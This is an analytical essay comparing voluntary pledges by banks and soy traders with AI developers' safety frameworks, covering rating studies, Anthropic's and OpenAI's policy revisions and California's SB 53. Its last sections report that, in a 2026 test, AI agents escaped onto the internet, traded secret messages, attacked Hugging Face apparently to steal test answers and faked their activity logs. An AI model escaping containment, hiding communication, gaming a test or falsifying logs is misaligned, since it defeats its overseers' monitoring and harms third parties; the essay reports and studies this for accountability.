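| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, followed by Canada's six largest banks |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese financial groups leave, including Sumitomo Mitsui |
| April 2025 | The remaining members drop the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming |
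| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance begins a vote on giving up membership altogether |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes and leaves its guidance for banks to use as they like |

Campaigners complained from the start that the alliance's members were still financing companies that opened new oil fields and coal mines, but the alliance more than tripled in size during those complaints. The first big American bank to leave did so a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

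American politicians had been pressing the banks to justify their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents about it from six large banks. Texas examined whether member banks were boycotting energy companies, because under state law a boycott could lose them business with public bodies. Some members of Congress alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). No court had ruled on the allegation when the banks left. A similar group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, pulled out (ESG Dive, 2025).

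The attorneys general accused banks of boycotting oil companies, which assumes that the pledge affected lending, while the campaigners complained that it did not. The evidence leans towards the campaigners' view. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers*, a review of a 2025 lecture by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk, reports that companies treated banks' demands to decarbonise as a cost of doing business and did not change their behaviour.

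Leaving the alliance did not settle what became of a bank's own targets:

- Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 and 2050 targets for the emissions it finances in February 2025, two months after it left.
- Morgan Stanley had already loosened its 2030 targets in October 2024, while it was still a member.
- HSBC, also while still a member, put back a target for its own operations and supply chain from 2030 to 2050.
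- Barclays said that it would keep its targets.

Judging these banks by their membership would have led to the wrong conclusion about Morgan Stanley and HSBC, and possibly to the opposite error about Barclays.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Brazil's soy traders made a promise that was much easier to check. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, they agreed to stop buying soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon. The cut-off date for deforestation later became July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies that bought about 90 per cent of the Amazon's soy all applied the same rule, and that a single system monitored individual farms for the whole industry. NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* adds that the monitors used satellite images, that traders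 had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and that independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year.

Before the moratorium, nearly a third of the growth in soy came from clearing forest directly. Afterwards that share fell almost to zero, while the area under soy more than tripled, mostly on land that farmers had cleared before 2008. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the moratorium reduced deforestation in the areas at risk from soy by 35 per cent, or 1.8 million hectares, in its first ten years.

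Some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado, the savanna south of the Amazon. The environmental group WWF, which helped run the moratorium, paid for the 2026 research, though the 35 per cent figure comes from an earlier study. Even allowing generously for displaced clearing and WWF's involvement, the moratorium did far more than the Roundtable's statement.

The soy moratorium ended anyway. Farmers had long objected that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets them clear up to a fifth of their land in the Amazon forest. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law withholding tax incentives from companies that went beyond legal requirements, and other states followed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Mato Grosso to go ahead (Reuters, *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'*, 2025). Later that year, Brazil's competition authority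 called the agreement "anticompetitive" (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*, 2026).

The Mato Grosso law took effect on 1 January 2026. Four days later the traders' association, Abiove, announced it was leaving the Soy Moratorium, and companies including Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi also withdrew, as Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports. By July the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

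On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but also that states could deny tax incentives to those who followed it. The traders therefore still had no financial reason to return. Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense (Associated Press, 2026).

Rausch and colleagues doubt that the moratorium harmed soy farmers much. Farmers in the areas it covered received about the same prices as those nearby, and they could expand by nearly 20 per cent on land they had already cleared. The researchers think some of the opposition came from people who profit from clearing forest and selling the land, which would mean that people opposed the moratorium partly because it was limiting deforestation.

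### Exposure or cost

| Pledge | Did it affect conduct? | Had critics called it hollow? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 climate targets that disappeared | Some did; 63% would have failed | Hardly ever | Companies stopped mentioning them |
| Business Roundtable statement | Little sign of it | Yes, from 2019 | Still in place five years later |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Doubtful | Yes, from the start | Closed in October 2025 |
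| Amazon Soy Moratorium | Yes | No, the main complaint was that it was too strict | Traders left in January 2026 |

How burdensome a pledge was to keep explains these cases better than how thoroughly it was exposed. The Roundtable's statement was the most thoroughly exposed of the four, and it survived because it was easy to keep. The banks and the soy traders both left when a change in politics made membership burdensome. The soy traders' timing supports this especially well, since they put up with years of complaints but left within a week of losing the tax incentives.

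Exposure may still have contributed to the banks' departure. After years of criticism, few environmentalists were eager to defend the alliance, and the banks might have put up with some trouble in Texas to keep a pledge that customers admired. But the traders left the soy moratorium even though political parties and campaign groups were defending it at the Supreme Court, which had not yet decided.

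The collapse of a pledge is therefore poor evidence that it was hollow. Suppose that 60 out of 100 pledges are hollow, and that political pressure ends three quarters of all pledges, hollow and real alike. It then ends 45 hollow pledges and 30 real ones, so 60 per cent of the collapsed pledges are hollow, the same share as in the original 100. The share could be lower if real pledges provoke more opposition and hollow ones cost less to keep. If pressure ended half the hollow pledges and three quarters of the real ones, only half of the collapsed pledges would be hollow.

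The pressure on the banks and the soy traders also exploited a weakness of joint pledges, which is that an agreement among competitors can look like a cartel. A company acting alone avoids that charge. But competitors who all make the same promise are harder to undercut, which helped the moratorium work. Most of the soy traders still have their own commitments to reduce deforestation, but Rausch and colleagues expect these to be less consistent without a shared monitoring system.

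What happens after a pledge ends is a better guide to whether it was hollow. If soy farmers start clearing forest again, the moratorium had been holding them back. Rausch and colleagues predict that, without it, Brazil will lose about 1.4 million more hectares of Amazon forest over the next decade, give or take 0.7 million. If the banks keep lending to oil and coal companies much as they did before 2025, the alliance had probably made little difference. Biofuel demand, oil prices and elections will also affect the results, so it may take several years to tell.

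## AI safety frameworks under voluntary scrutiny, 2023 to 2026

The banks and the soy traders gave up their pledges when keeping them became a burden. AI developers' safety promises have also become harder to keep since 2023, because many take effect only when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and models have been approaching those levels. Before SB 53 came into force in January 2026, no American law made developers follow their own frameworks. Journalists, campaigners and researchers did most of the checking by reading what the companies published.

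### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), reporting publicly on what their models can do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept the commitments.

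Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point only where a document showed that the company had kept its promise.

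The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, or about eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies across three indicators. Eleven companies earned none of these points.

The scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unguarded, and security teams have good reason to disclose little. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies also build few models of their own and have little to guard. Conversely, a company can earn a point by describing a programme that its staff ignore.

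President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments. In September 2026 the White House obtained a new promise when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

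The Accord followed a run of safety failures at AI companies and, according to Basu, made self-regulation Washington's official response. Congress similarly accepted the Harkin–Engel Protocol on child labour in cocoa instead of a labelling law. The Accord does mention possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

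### Who published a framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each had published by about March 2025:

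| Published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, NAVER |
| Early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

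The deadline seems to have worked, since seven of the twelve frameworks, counting xAI's draft, came out around then. But publishing a document is the easiest part of the Seoul promise, and at least nine of the twenty signatories still did not publish a full framework on time. The number of companies with a framework was still twelve in December 2025.

### How reviewers rated the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated all twelve frameworks in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

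Industries with decades of accidents behind them set a demanding standard for AI companies, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when they wrote about pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification.

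The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, publishes a broader rating, the AI Safety Index, which covers safety practices as well as frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. A panel of experts reviews the evidence and assigns letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies received a D or D−, and no company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks.

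SaferAI assessed companies' written promises, and the Index panel relied mainly on public information and companies' answers to a survey. Neither had the access to check whether staff follow the rules. SaferAI's ratings can also go out of date quickly, because each applies to one version of a policy. Anthropic replaced the highest-scoring policy two months after the ratings came out.

### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.4

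Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 ranked precautions in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Once tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place or stop. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the changes:

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
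| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin between tests; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
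| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; outside review in some cases | The promise to hold back a dangerous model whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April to May 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public risk report | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

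Versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 also redefined some of the capability thresholds, which is hard to classify as tightening or loosening.

Before publishing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, and the results are still on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests had not established the required safety margin. The new version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said it made these changes because rushing made tests worse and nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

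Both explanations are plausible, and few companies publish their own lapses. But the company also changed the rule to fit its conduct, as the battery maker did. Under version 2.0, a four-month gap between tests no longer counted as a failure.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4. It exempted ASL-3 security from having to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft by an employee.

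### The end of the unconditional promise

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, split this commitment into safeguards that Anthropic planned to put in place regardless of what its competitors did and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

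Some promises to delay a model remain, but they depend on competitors. In the current version of its framework, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. If all competitors with such models have strong precautions, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay its own model until it does. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and lack strong precautions. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which an unconditional promise would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

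Anthropic (2026), in the announcement of version 3.0, gave three main reasons for the change:

- *The thresholds were ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
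- *Governments had not acted.* Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments and other companies to adopt safeguards together.
- *The higher levels might be impossible for one company.* The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

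Some critics had expected the change. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. She argues that the policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and that similar requirements should apply to everyone.

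Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change by arguing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. Critics could also use this argument, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous delay, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to say it has not, so they may answer more honestly under a milder rule.

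Anthropic's unconditional promise lasted two years and five months. Its removal is difficult to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, which contained no exception for careless competitors. Nobody had shown that Anthropic had released a model in breach of the unconditional promise, so it did not end because a violation was exposed. Like the soy traders, Anthropic gave up a demanding promise because of the cost of keeping it, although it did so before bearing the full cost.

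The softer commitments have led to some work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. The company has also published risk reports, and METR tested one of them harder than any outsider could have using only the public text.

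### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The first version barred OpenAI from releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the second version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

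OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, such as the mass manipulation of voters, as a risk under the framework. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the issue through its terms of use. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the first version's highest level had covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. He agreed that society would also have to respond to such a model, but thought OpenAI should still test for one.

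OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as stricter, with a sharper focus on the most serious risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. This is partly fair, because the medium limit in the first version applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a company that judged its own safeguards generously could have released almost any model.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and after OpenAI's model Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. New monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to cross the threshold and would need stronger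 safeguards.

Devoting that much computing power to safeguards is better evidence of sincerity than any wording, because computing power is AI companies' scarcest resource. But OpenAI did so after a breach that had already embarrassed it. This shows that the company will commit resources to safeguards after an incident, and it is unclear whether the framework alone would have made it do so beforehand.

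### What happened when outsiders found a gap

In most of the cases below, an outsider found that a company's conduct differed from what it had promised. In one, the company reported the difference itself. Critics also said that OpenAI breached SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, but that is a separate dispute about the law.

| Case | Promise | Who exposed the gap | The company's answer | Time to a change | Fate |
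|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Test models every three months | Anthropic | The tests were three days late, with minimal risk | 0 days; the same announcement set a six-month interval | Reworded |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Publish one by February 2025 | The Midas Project and others | A draft consisting largely of placeholders | About 180 days after the deadline | Made real, late |
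| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Publish a safety report for each leading new model | Fortune | A report was "forthcoming" | About 7 days after Fortune's article | Made real, late |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Do not release a model that lies more than half the time on a set test | The Midas Project | The limit did not apply to a coding model | No change to the release | Persisted unchanged |
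| Google's updated Deep Think, 2026 | Repeat safety tests after a material gain in performance | The Midas Project | Tests of an earlier model applied; later, that it had run more tests | 7 days to a report on a related model | Unclear |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the White House in 2023 and made similar promises in Seoul. Google had told them on 2 April that the information was coming, and it published a short model card about a week after their article appeared.

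Google might have published the card then anyway, so the article may have changed little. OpenAI had also published a safety report late that year, weeks after releasing the Deep Research tool it covered. But Google did produce separate documents for later models, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, which covers a mode in which the model reasons longer before it answers.

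On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The Midas Project asked where the new evaluations were. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones.

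On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and users had spent a week with a leading model whose evaluations nobody outside the company could read. If Deep Think did run on the older model, longer reasoning might explain the higher score. But the framework's criterion is how much performance improves, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. Google's second answer may settle whether it ran tests, but outsiders have no evidence of them beyond the company's statement.

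xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much clearer rule. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit of 50 per cent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit was not meant for a model designed to write code. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. That could mean that the rule had begun to influence training, or that xAI had trained the model to pass the test.

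These five cases are well known, and in four of them the scrutiny came mainly from a magazine or one small watchdog, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies break their promises. Companies did change faster than in most of the older cases, such as DWS and Wells Fargo, probably because Google and xAI only had to publish a document. In the one case where keeping the promise would have meant withholding a finished product, the company released the product and reinterpreted the promise.

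### Learning from experience or lowering the bar

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their revisions as learning. The first frameworks dealt with models that did not yet exist, and some of their rules turned out to be impractical. Anthropic's policy also produced results. The company says that having to meet its ASL-3 standard led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers. It activated the standard without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers later drew on them.

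In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way such a policy can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei heads the company that benefits, but his account resembles what happened at the Equator banks, where specialists hired to apply a standard pressed their employers to do more.

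On the other reading, companies weaken their requirements as they get close to having to meet them. The timing and content of Anthropic's revisions support this. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it. Two weeks before version 3.0, it said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Since 2024, it has mostly added provisions on reports, reviews and oversight, and mostly removed conditions it must meet before training or releasing a model.

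Timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a company also learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, and may only then notice a clause that was badly drafted years earlier. A company's stated reasons are more informative when they could also have justified a stricter rule. Ambiguous test results, for example, are as good an argument for acting earlier as for making the commitment more flexible. Anthropic acted early with ASL-3, when the safeguards were affordable, and chose flexibility for the higher levels, where they might not be.

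The threshold for automated AI research provided a further test in late 2026. In July, version 3.4 made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed merely because AI tools had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if the overall pace was constant or slowing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A cynic would have expected Anthropic to keep finding reasons why the threshold had not been crossed.

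Karnofsky's argument would predict this candour, since the announcement no longer obliged Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, such an announcement leads to security and monitoring work, and to an outside review of any risk report that the company heavily redacts. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had removed its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of competitors. The pause covers only general release, whereas the old promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause at any time.

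## AI safety frameworks under legal scrutiny and inside access

Anthropic can end its pause at any time because no law required it. But since January 2026, California has been able to punish large AI developers that break their own published safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies since the autumn.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must:

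- write a safety framework, publish it and follow it
- publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework and the results
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow the framework
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days
- let employees who work on these risks report dangers and violations without retaliation

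The framework has to cover ten topics, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects model weights. The company sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

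SB 53 therefore targets policy–practice decoupling but does much less about means–ends decoupling. A company complies if it promises one test a year and runs it, even if its models become dangerous between tests. A company that can't keep a promise may also replace it with an easier one, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Companies that fear greenwashing penalties can stop talking about the environment, but SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework, though they can still write it vaguely.

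Employees can sue over retaliation, but only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while drafting the law, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would also have required outside audits from 2030.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the largest fine for one violation would be:

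$1 million / $13 billion ≈ 0.008 per cent of annual revenue

OpenAI earned that much about every 40 minutes. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue even for the smallest company the law fully covers. Vanguard's penalty in Australia was about 4 per cent of its revenue, and OpenAI would have to receive the maximum penalty for 520 violations to reach that share. A fine this small would hardly matter in the battery maker's calculation about its green claims. A finding that a company broke the law could still drive away customers or encourage other lawsuits.

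New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union can impose far larger fines. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $390 million. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how companies respond.

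### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. The framework called for extra safeguards at that risk level to protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

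According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company had also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and diverted suspicious traffic to a weaker model. These safeguards protect against customers who misuse the model, but the dispute was about the model itself misbehaving.

OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

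Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, did not find the wording ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified it before it had a model that might need the safeguards. Instead, it explained the rule in the same report that announced the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and under SB 53 it keeps that advantage unless the Attorney General goes to court.

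The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No SB 53 case over the model had become public by the time California sued OpenAI under other laws in November.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each kind except manipulation.

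The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none and alleged three violations of SB 53. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

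The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some room to argue. Under the framework, OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them when deciding whether to accept a risk. The company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It could also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them in its safety reports.

That defence has a weakness, because SB 53 separately requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, readers could reasonably expect to find it in the summary. If it assigned none, it has to explain why assessing the risk was not practicable, even though its agents had escaped from a test that summer. A court might accept that its other evaluations were enough, but no court has considered the question.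 OpenAI would face at most $3 million in penalties for three violations.

Using two frameworks also makes OpenAI's most demanding promise harder to enforce. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its highest cybersecurity tier in nearly the same words as the critical level, but its section on safeguards allows continued development if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. California could have trouble penalising a broken promise to halt if the promise is only in the document OpenAI did not designate under SB 53. It could still penalise false statements about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks, whichever document contains them.

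### The July attack on Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking skills in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models used a software flaw to get onto the internet. About 1,200 AI agents (programs that use a model to act with little supervision) found a message board where they left each other secret messages, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 700 of them then attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

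OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached the critical level. OpenAI did not answer her questions about it. The definition was again open to dispute, since one way to reach the level is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". But OpenAI could no longer easily use its February defence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because agents that had worked by themselves for days seemed to have it.

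At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Reportable incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals or alters model weights, and a person is hurt or killed | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far smaller |
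| A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a form of deception. They did so during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. It is less clear whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The official's reading is reasonable, but another regulator could have reached the opposite conclusion.

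Legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. That spares companies from reporting every odd result, but the state may not learn about near misses. Mine inspectors in the United States, by contrast, record hazards such as a missing machine guard before anyone is injured.

The reporting rule is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so OpenAI could have broken SB 53 in July even if it had nothing to report. The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file, because those reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

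### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances with its alleged conduct:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and supervised experiments constantly | It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
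| It tested models in secure environments strong enough to contain them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models |

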